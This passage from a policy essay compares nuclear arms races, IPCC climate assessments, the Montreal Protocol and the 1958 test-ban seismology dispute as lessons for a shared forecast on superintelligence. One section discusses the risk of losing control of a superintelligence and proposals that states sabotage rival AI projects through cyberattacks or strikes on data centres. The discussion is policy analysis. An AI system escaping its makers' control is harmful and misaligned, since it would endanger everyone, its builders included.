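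Soviet leaders misread the United States in turn. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, they took detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort and enlarged their own. The Americans were then still in no great hurry. An accurate account of the American programme might have calmed Moscow in 1948, but it would have been much less reassuring after January 1950.

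*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a later reassessment, concluded that Oppenheimer's committee was basically right. Even if the Soviet Union had built the weapon first, America's large stock of atomic bombs would probably have kept the country safe. If so, the officials who favoured building the hydrogen bomb overestimated the value of getting it first. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have held back if the United States had.

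### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States armed itself against Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite soon after. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about mass production. Flights by U-2 spy planes found little sign of a large force, but President Eisenhower kept the evidence secret, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

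The mistaken forecast explains only part of the American build-up. Eisenhower had resisted larger increases despite similar estimates, while Kennedy expanded the missile programmes early in 1961 and did not reverse the expansion when the supposed gap disappeared. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Still, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. This suggests that a trusted count of missiles would have restrained the build-up more than another description of what missiles could do.

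Correcting the error also had risks. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration publicly said the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. A year later Khrushchev was secretly putting missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to narrow the American lead.

### When fear supported limits

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither could expect to gain by starting a nuclear war. McNamara argued that missile defences would only lead both sides to build more missiles to overwhelm them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected at a summit in 1967 that defences save lives. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. They also froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Later treaties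 helped reduce the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both understood the hydrogen bomb since the early 1950s and had kept building, so fear of shared destruction was not enough by itself to produce the 1972 agreements. By 1972 their forces were also roughly equal, which left neither with a decisive lead to protect, and both had satellites that could count the other side's launchers. The satellites could not count the warheads inside each missile. The agreements did not limit these warheads, and their numbers kept rising.

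### Superintelligence as a decisive weapon

People have used forecasts that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage to argue for different policies. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that human-level AI was plausible by 2027 and urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. He argued that a comfortable lead would give it time to work on safety and then let it negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

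*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) starts from much the same forecast but argues against racing. It objects that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would accept the terms it was offered and would not attack before it fell too far behind. The plan also assumes that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be under control.

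Hendrycks and colleagues draw a third conclusion, that rivals will threaten to sabotage any project that might give its owner a decisive advantage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of advantage a state might fear. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure would give its owner great power but leave the victim's nuclear deterrent intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the deterrent, for example by finding every submarine and stopping every missile.

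Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival has a reason to attack a leading state's AI project whether the project is likely to succeed or fail. If the leading state keeps control of its AI, it threatens its rivals' survival, and if it loses control, it threatens everyone's. A shared forecast could make the deterrent clearer by showing which projects would be destabilising. It could also show a worried government how long it had left to act. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. To keep the threat from leading to war, they recommend that states agree on steps of escalation, be more open about their data centres, and build them far from cities.

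*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is less sure that sabotage would work. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a project, and open strikes on data centres would be very dangerous because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. Governments might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if its AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. The paper also cites Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures protecting a nuclear arsenal. If he is right, explaining this in a forecast could weaken the case for both racing and sabotage.

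*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that uncertainty about who would win makes cooperation more attractive. Neither side can be confident of its lead, because new methods keep appearing and each may already have penetrated the other's systems. If the winner became clear, the loser might consider extreme measures, such as a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable data centres. Even if doubt about winning encourages restraint, doubt about whether a rival has begun to race makes restraint harder. In 1940, not knowing whether Germany was working on an atomic bomb gave Britain a reason to start.

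### Whether Chinese leaders share the forecast

In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" There is much less evidence that Chinese leaders expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites China's public statements and behaviour as reasons to doubt that it is racing, along with the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear race. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. The paper adds that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from competitive policies.

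Some evidence suggests that China may be pursuing superintelligence. Its official aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 is competitive, though it does not mention superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, named superintelligence as a goal, and NBC News reported soon afterwards that people in China were starting to discuss it. However, a company's ambitions are weak evidence of what the Communist Party's leaders believe. China has a small share of the world's AI computing power, but American export controls may explain this better than a lack of interest.

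The nuclear cases give little support to any general rule about what to assume when a rival's progress is unknown. Officials who assumed the worst were wrong about the scale of the German bomb project and the number of Soviet missiles, but right that Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb. The lack of public signs that China is racing is therefore only moderately reassuring. Acting on the assumption of a race could also start one, as Fuchs's information seems to have done in Moscow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold.

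### Danger and prize in the same forecast

An honest report on superintelligence would probably have to describe both how dangerous it is and how much power it might give its owner. In the earlier two-state game, a 40% danger made racing alone worth less than the status quo (0.6 against 0.7). If the same report also leads both governments to value winning at 1.5 instead of 1, racing alone is worth 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. The danger would then have to exceed about 53% for a state to hold back when its rival does.

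The report could also raise the risk of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have less reason to launch a preventive war over it. A forecast that made them worry about losing control of it might also make them worry about a rival winning the race to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would then accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people said during the Cold War that they would be "better dead than Red".

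AI differs from the hydrogen bomb in one way that favours restraint. The bomb's main danger was that an enemy would use it, so a state could see having its own as protection. A superintelligence that its makers could not control would endanger them too, so they would gain nothing by building it first. The nearest equivalent in 1949 was the fear that a few explosions would poison the atmosphere, which McMahon dismissed as a makeweight argument. Today's advocates of racing argue instead that the leading state could use its extra time to solve the problem of control.

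A forecast could test that answer by estimating how long a lead would last, how much safety work it would allow, and how likely the winner would be to keep control. Low estimates would make winning look less valuable as well as more dangerous. But Lilienthal also told Truman that the hydrogen bomb would add little to American strength, and he lost the argument. Dean replied that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly". A government may go ahead even when it expects to gain very little, if it compares winning with a rival's victory rather than with a world in which nobody builds the weapon.

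## What agreed science achieved on climate and ozone

The American officials who split over the hydrogen bomb agreed on the facts, but they all served one government. Rival governments have agreed in writing on the facts of climate change six times since 1990, through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two United Nations bodies set up the IPCC in 1988, and it now has 195 member countries. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess thousands of published papers on the causes of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), and the IPCC does no research of its own.

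### How governments approve a scientific text

Each main report consists of long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone do a third review. According to the IPCC (2024), governments accept the chapters as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line. But they approve the summary line by line, by consensus, in a meeting with the authors.

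A single government can therefore stall a sentence it dislikes, but it can't dictate a replacement. Fielder Cook (2022) notes in *IPCC 56th Session Mitigation of Climate Change FWCC interventions* that delegates cannot change the chapters and that the IPCC may refuse any wording that compromises the science. Governments can make a true statement vaguer or get it left out, but they have much less power to insert a false one.

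This procedure makes it hard for any government to disown the text afterwards. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that approval makes states active participants in the assessment and gives them a sense of owning it. Approval also creates common knowledge, because each government has seen all the others approve the same words.

Agreeing on the wording takes time and often makes it less clear. At a 1995 IPCC meeting in Madrid, the scientists wanted to report an "appreciable" human influence on the climate, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected. By one participant's account, the meeting considered about 28 other words before the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible". The change weakened the sentence but kept its main claim, which two large oil exporters had now approved.

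Later disputes have often concerned money. Bomzan's *IPCC* (2022) describes long arguments over the phrase "losses and damages", which resembles the term poorer countries use when they seek payment for harm from warming. In 2023 governments finished approving a 36-page summary more than 48 hours late (Bose and Bomzan, *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval*, 2023). EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded that large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the summary's message. Long meetings also favour rich countries, since small delegations often have to fly home before the end.

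### Thirty years of firmer findings and rising emissions

If doubt about the science had been the main obstacle to cutting emissions, they should have begun to fall as the doubt shrank. The Global Carbon Project figures below are for carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement in the year of each agreement.

| What the IPCC had concluded | What governments then agreed | World emissions |
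|---|---|---|
| 1990: the warming seen so far could still be natural | 1992 climate convention, with no binding cuts | 23 billion tonnes |
| 1995: a "discernible" human influence | 1997 Kyoto Protocol, with binding cuts for industrial countries | 24 billion tonnes |
| 2013: humans "extremely likely" to be the main cause | 2015 Paris Agreement, with targets that each country sets itself | 35 billion tonnes |
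| 2021: human influence "unequivocal" | 2023 call to move away from fossil fuels | 37 billion tonnes |

By 2025 emissions had reached about 38 billion tonnes, roughly two-thirds more than in 1992. The first agreement rested on the weakest evidence, but it asked for very little, and the US Senate approved it with no votes against. Kyoto would have required the United States, but not China or India, to cut emissions, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on American withdrawal from the climate bodies says that domestic opposition centred on that exemption. The industrial countries that kept to Kyoto met their combined target, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc, but emissions growth elsewhere far outweighed their cuts.

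Emissions might have risen faster without the agreed findings. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected current policies to lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, while the outlook a decade earlier had been well above 3°C. Joanna Depledge, a researcher on climate negotiations, told Carbon Brief that the treaties have in a way already done their job, since the world is well on the way to a lower-carbon economy. Cheap solar power explains part of that change, and it is hard to say how much of the fall in its price came from policies that the IPCC's findings encouraged. The improvement also isn't secure. Associated Press' *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (October 2026) reported that a new UN assessment projected more warming than the previous year's, partly because of American policy.

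### Approving a report without accepting it

In 2015 the governments meeting in Paris asked the IPCC to report on what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C. The scientists concluded in October 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by nearly half within 12 years. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*, Saudi Arabia resisted the report's summary until the end of the approval meeting and gave way only when it was about to be named as the one country blocking it.

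Two months later, at a climate summit in Katowice, most governments wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. In a transcript in REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018), the American delegate explained that approving the summary did not imply endorsing its findings. Ronny Jumeau, a negotiator for Seychelles, complained that people were "negotiating as if the 1.5 report never came out". The summit eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" and, according to C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Katowice*, removed the language summarising the report's contents.

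All four governments had allowed the report's summary to be approved line by line, but they would not base their decisions on it, so it never became a shared forecast. Embarrassment worked as a means of pressure in October, when Saudi Arabia stood alone, but failed in December, when Saudi Arabia had three partners, including the United States. In AI talks between two rivals, a government that refused to act on a forecast would have only one other government to embarrass it.

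### The dispute over when to publish

Governments have also argued about when the IPCC should publish its next reports. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the second one ends in late 2028. Many governments want the IPCC to publish all three main reports of its seventh assessment before then. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal in arguing that the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions should come out only after the stocktake. That meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable.

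Bomzan (2026) reports in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that four timetables were still under consideration when the session broke up. The fastest would deliver the last report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. This ten-month gap, which has been fought over for almost three years, decides whether a major negotiation will have the new evidence. India denied any wish to delay and said that a tight schedule would shut out scientists from developing countries. Saudi Arabia complained of a timetable driven by "the political priorities of a select group". An oil exporter has an obvious reason to want the reports late, but Kenya does not, so the worry about overstretched scientists is probably sincere in at least some cases.

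Research on why only some assessments change policy helps explain this quarrel. In *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson compared many cases and found that an assessment's influence depends on its salience, credibility and legitimacy. An assessment is salient if it bears on a choice its users face and arrives in time, credible if they believe its evidence and reasoning, and legitimate if they think the process treated their concerns and their experts fairly. Each audience judges these qualities for itself, and improving one can damage another.

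Countries that want the IPCC's reports before the stocktake are arguing for salience. India and Kenya are arguing for legitimacy, and Russia, which wants more time for authors and reviewers, is arguing for credibility. A faster schedule would make the reports more salient but could make them less legitimate and less credible. A government that simply doesn't want the findings to be used could also make these arguments as a pretext.

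Mitchell and his colleagues explained influence on governments that might be persuaded. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave both the IPCC and the 1992 convention. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), the order as published in the Federal Register, cites American interests and does not mention any scientific error. But four months earlier Trump had told the UN General Assembly that climate change was a "con job", so his government rejected both the findings and the policies that other countries drew from them.

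The IPCC has no formal exit procedure, and the United States had in effect already left. It missed both of the IPCC's 2025 sessions, the first it had missed since 1988, and nominated no authors. Universities nominated scientists themselves, so the new assessment still had 55 authors from American institutions, by Carbon Brief's count. American funding is harder to replace, because the United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* puts the US payment for 2024 at about $1.8 million and the next largest, from Germany, at $383,000.

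On 4 December 2026 the remaining governments agreed a budget for 2027, which averted an immediate shutdown, but put off the timetable again until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's work on physical science, as saying the work could continue "but under very difficult conditions". A joint AI forecaster that depended on American or Chinese funding would face the same risk, and rules on sharing data or inspecting code would not protect it.

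### What negotiators knew about ozone in 1987

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up and destroy it. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, with much weaker evidence than climate negotiators had in Paris.

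Estimates of the eventual damage had been falling. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but in 1984 it expected them to destroy only 2–4%. In 1985 British scientists announced that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left the Antarctic hole out of their discussions because its cause was still unknown. He considered it remarkable that governments had accepted real costs to prevent a danger that was still theoretical.

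The negotiators did have a joint assessment, which NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies published in 1986. About 150 scientists from several countries worked on it, and they projected that continued emissions at the 1980 rate would cut ozone by about 9% in the second half of the 21st century. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives this assessment much of the credit. Competing national reports had let each government choose the science it liked, and a single authoritative report narrowed what negotiators could plausibly dispute.

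The protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Decisive evidence came after the signing. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown research aircraft into the Antarctic hole announced results that pointed strongly to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed the cause and reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern hemisphere, where most people live. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Every UN member has since joined the protocol. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

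Better science helped governments restrict ozone-depleting chemicals faster, but only once they had a treaty they could tighten. They could adjust the limits on listed chemicals by vote, without asking every parliament to ratify a new agreement, so a new finding could lead to a new limit within about two years.

### Why the United States led on one and not the other

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes the difference between the two problems largely to American self-interest. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2008) compares official and academic estimates of each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States.

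| Action | Cost to the United States | Benefit to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, all members complying | $21 billion | $3,575 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $21 billion | $1,373 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $325 billion | $12 billion |

Most of the benefit of protecting the ozone layer came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, some more than a century away, so the total depends heavily on how the analysts valued those lives. But even if they had overstated the total sixty-fold, the United States would still have gained by acting alone. In terms of the earlier two-state game, restraint was its best choice whatever other states did. Under Kyoto, the United States would have gained far less than the treaty would cost it, even if every country had complied. The benefit was small because Kyoto exempted developing countries and would have slowed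 warming only slightly.

The environment agency published its full analysis of the Montreal Protocol in 1988, after the signing, but President Reagan's economic advisers had already reached a similar conclusion during the negotiations. Until then the administration had been divided, and the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Sunstein, in a passage quoted on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012), calls Reagan an "environmentalist hero" on ozone even though Reagan generally disliked costly environmental rules.

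Britain offers a useful check on this explanation. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, point out that Britain was reluctant to limit CFCs but later favoured limits on greenhouse gases, while the United States did the reverse. Both countries had excellent scientists who read the same journals, so the switch can be explained by a difference in interests but hardly by a difference in knowledge. Britain had a large CFC exporter to protect, whereas the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and its producers feared that Congress would impose further limits on them alone.

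Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein's comparison plays down important differences between the two problems and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. The Kyoto figures, for instance, come from a single economic model by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, and would be different if the treaty had been a first step toward deeper cuts, as Montreal turned out to be.

### The producers, the trade ban and the fund

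CFCs were a small business for a few large companies. DuPont, the American chemical firm, made about a quarter of the world's supply but earned only about 2% of its revenue from it. In 1986 it dropped its opposition to international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The timing only partly supports critics who have concluded that DuPont wanted a treaty so that it could sell more expensive chemicals. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman wrote to senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Twenty days later, after the international panel had reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. The new science seems to have mattered to DuPont, though by then the treaty was already set to remove half its market.

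Two further measures changed the incentives of other countries. Members could not buy CFCs, or later products containing them, from countries outside the treaty. A trade ban can turn a prisoner's dilemma, in which no country joins, into an assurance game, in which each country joins if enough others do. Suppose ten countries each gain 1 whenever any country joins a treaty, and joining costs a country 5. A country that joins loses 4 on balance, so none does. Now suppose members and non-members stop trading with each other, and each lost trading partner costs a country 1. If seven countries have joined, an outsider loses 7 by staying out. By joining, it would lose 4 as before, plus 2 for the trading partners still outside, a total of 6. It therefore joins, and so do the other two. If only six have joined, staying out costs 6 and joining costs 7, so the outsider stays out.

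The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the ozone protocol's trade measures worked in much this way. To avoid starting with too few participants, the protocol would also take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

The second measure was a $160 million fund, which industrial countries created in 1990 to help poorer members switch to substitutes. China and India had stayed out because they wanted cheap refrigerators, so the industrial countries promised to raise the fund to $240 million if both joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that rich countries could afford these payments because substitutes made the benefits of action so much larger than its costs. The likely victims of climate change are mostly poor and cannot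 pay the wealthy emitters to stop.

### Weighing the explanations

Better science is the weakest of the rival explanations for the ozone treaty itself, since climate negotiators have had more of it and have achieved less. A stronger explanation is that action on ozone was cheap, but nobody knew in 1987 how cheap it would be. Parson emphasises that most of the substitutes for CFCs arrived after the limits. The treaty's members set up panels of engineers from the industries that used CFCs, who reported how soon each use could end. Electronics companies, which had thought CFCs essential for cleaning circuit boards, found that they could use water or skip the cleaning. A forecast made in 1985 from existing technology would have greatly overstated the cost of limiting CFCs.

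The other explanations are difficult to separate because each depended on the rest. The trade ban would have been hard to enforce if there had been hundreds of producers, and the fund would have been far too small if substitutes had been expensive. Two treaties are also too few for a proper comparison, though a third agreement adds a little evidence. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The US Senate, which never voted on Kyoto, approved the change in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with the chemical industry in favour. It did so even though the measure rested on climate science that many senators had long disputed. There were few producers, substitutes were ready, and the trade rules and the fund already existed, which suggests that interests and institutions matter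 more than how firmly governments agree on the science.

Agreed science still helped a treaty of this kind by revealing violations. In 2018 researchers found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and the emissions soon fell again. The findings led to restraint quickly because China had already accepted the limit and had no interest in defending the breach.

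### Where AI resembles each case

Like the ozone case, AI involves few producers. A handful of companies in two countries build the most capable systems, and they rely on advanced chips that come largely from one manufacturer in Taiwan. Members of an AI treaty could therefore refuse to supply chips to countries outside it. American export controls already restrict the supply to China, but they give China no reason to accept limits. Signing an agreement would not lift them, whereas the Montreal trade ban ended for any country that joined. The threat to withhold chips would also weaken as China learned to make better ones.

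AI is closer to fossil fuels than to CFCs in how much governments would have to give up. Replacing CFCs meant using a different gas in refrigerators, whereas limiting advanced AI might mean slower economic growth, delays in new medicines and weaker armed forces. Nobody knows of a full substitute, although a treaty that covered only the most dangerous systems would require giving up less than one that covered all of them. The ozone experience suggests asking a panel of engineers to estimate how much of AI's expected benefit narrower or more closely supervised systems could still provide. An estimate that little would be lost might persuade a government that a high estimate of the danger had not.

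AI changes faster than the ozone layer or the climate. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, and governments could wait that long because CFC use changed slowly. An AI assessment that took six or seven years, as an IPCC assessment does, would describe systems that were long out of date. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) notes that the UN's new scientific panel on AI is to report every year and can issue shorter briefs in between, with less scientific scrutiny. The panel's designers also tried to keep it independent of governments. This should make its reports faster and perhaps more credible, but governments will find it easier to disown findings they never approved.

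Neither treaty had to overcome a large advantage to being first. A country that kept making CFCs after everyone else had stopped would gain some sales of cheap refrigerators, but no government feared that it would use them to dominate its rivals. The $240 million that helped bring in China and India was enough because staying out would have gained them only cheaper refrigerators. DuPont stood to gain by being first to replace the dangerous product, whereas AI companies and governments expect to gain by building the dangerous product sooner. A trade ban and a fund could still make staying outside an AI treaty less attractive, but they would have to outweigh whatever a government believed it could gain by winning.

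## How agreed findings on nuclear test detection were reopened

In August 1958, American and Soviet scientists agreed on a joint report about how to detect secret nuclear tests. Less than five months later, the US government told Moscow that part of the report was too optimistic. New data had undone a finding that both rivals had accepted, whereas climate and ozone scientists mostly became more certain over time.

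Fallout from atmospheric tests had put the Soviet and American governments under pressure to stop testing. The Soviet Union wanted a ban first and controls later, while the United States would not sign until it knew it could catch a violator. Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Khrushchev at first called technical talks a delaying tactic and said that experts could not solve a political problem. President Eisenhower insisted that scientists first settle how to monitor a ban, and in May 1958 Khrushchev gave way. But Richards and Zavales (1996) write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that Soviet officials saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while American officials saw them as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

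### An agreement based on one underground test

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. They had little trouble with explosions in the air or the oceans. Underground tests were harder because they shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. The accepted way to tell them apart was by the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward, so every distant station should first record an upward movement. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should first record a downward movement. If the source is small, background tremors can hide this first movement.

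The scientists had data from only one underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton (1,700 tons of TNT) American explosion in September 1957 called Rainier. Two young American physicists calculated that the world would need about 650 monitoring stations to identify 90% of one-kiloton explosions. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested about 170 stations on land and ten ships. This network would correctly identify about 90% of earthquakes that were as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events of at least that size each year, and inspectors could visit the sites.

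Both sides accepted Penney's plan. Herbert Scoville of the CIA thought the Soviet scientists had negotiated in good faith. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, he wrote that they had given up theoretical claims when they saw American measurements, and had pressed for a system that could detect very small tests. A government planning to cheat would have wanted a less sensitive one.

James Fisk, who led the American delegation, was less sure that the plan was good enough. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), he tried desperately to find out from Washington whether its risks were acceptable but got no answer. He also suggested a report listing all three systems with their strengths and limits, but Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, would accept only one system. For the next three years, negotiators treated a network of about 170 to 180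 posts as fixed.

### What the Hardtack II tests changed

The United States set off several more underground explosions in October 1958 as part of the Hardtack II series. Two of them, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (about 19), gave seismologists enough data to check the Geneva estimates. Blanca went off the day before the treaty negotiations opened.

The new data led American seismologists to lower their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of a seismic signal, and earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. By that rule, a drop of 0.19 means about 1.5 times as many earthquakes could be mistaken for the same explosion. American officials said the number about doubled. But the original estimate had a margin of error of 0.4 in either direction, which alone could make the number of earthquakes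 2.5 times too high or too low.

The seismologists also found that the first movement had to be three times as large as the background noise to be reliable, but the Geneva scientists had assumed twice as large. With both changes, they concluded that the Geneva report's findings about 5-kiloton explosions were closer to the truth for 20-kiloton explosions. The number of unexplained events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more would rise at least tenfold, from 20–100 a year to 200–1,000.

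When American scientists first described these results to the Western negotiators in late November, they thought the change was within experimental error, according to Jacobson and Stein. A month later senior officials thought it serious enough to reopen the report. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records their meeting on 30 December, where Fisk told them that the new data were much more reliable than Rainier's, but that further tests could move the estimate in either direction. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons and had always doubted that a ban was wise, was already using the data to argue for a treaty that covered only the atmosphere.

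The officials agreed to show the data to the Soviet delegation before publishing them, and set up a panel to find ways to improve the monitoring system. But the panel did not report until March, so the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, had no remedy to offer when he presented the data on 5 January 1959. The panel recommended putting 100 seismometers at each station instead of ten, and thought that additional unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart could identify 98% of one-kiloton events in earthquake zones. By then Soviet negotiators had accused the Americans of using the data as an excuse to send ten times as many inspectors.

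The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, refused to discuss the data. He argued that someone could always discover new information, that political talks needed a fixed basis, and that the treaty's own control body could deal with the problem later. Moscow did not agree to send its seismologists back to Geneva until November.

### Two formulas for the same explosions

Seismologists on the two sides drew different lines through measurements of the same explosions. If M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons, the American formula was

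M = 3.65 + log Y,

and the Soviet formula was

M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y.

The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. The table shows how many more earthquakes the American formula implies under the rule of thumb above.

| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Earthquakes to rule out, American relative to Soviet |
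|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.5 times as many |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 2.1 times as many |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 1.3 times as many |

The formulas nearly agree for large explosions and differ most for the small ones that a violator would find easiest to hide. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now said 25,000. The Soviet delegation said 7,400 at first, and 3,000 in its final report.

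The American figure was more than eight times the final Soviet one, and the formulas account for a factor of only about 3.5. The rest probably came from different estimates of how common small earthquakes are. Wolfgang Panofsky, one of the American delegates, told Congress in 1960 that good records of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. He said the resulting uncertainty was considerably larger than the change from the Hardtack II data.

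### Stations, instruments and a large hole

Much of the dispute was about which measurements to use. For the Blanca explosion, the Soviet seismologist Yuri Riznichenko left out two Californian stations with unusually low readings, and all stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away. His average magnitude was 5.1, while the Americans, who used every reading, got 4.8. He left out the more distant group because a layer deep in the Earth weakens seismic waves that surface at roughly those distances. But he chose what to exclude after seeing the readings, and the exclusions favoured his government's position. The American statistician John Tukey told him that other statisticians would find his method very peculiar.

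The Soviet delegation also objected to the Benioff seismograph, the American instrument that had recorded the tests, because it did not match the one specified in 1958. During the talks, the scientists discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report could be read as describing different instruments, so each side believed the experts had endorsed its own. The only American scientist at the 1958 conference who was fluent in Russian had left before the final texts were ready.

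The Americans quickly built a seismograph to the Soviet specification and installed it in Oklahoma beside one of the American design. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the Soviet design was considerably worse at showing the first movement. The Soviet scientists still held that the Hardtack II recordings were irrelevant because the instruments were not exactly the ones agreed on.

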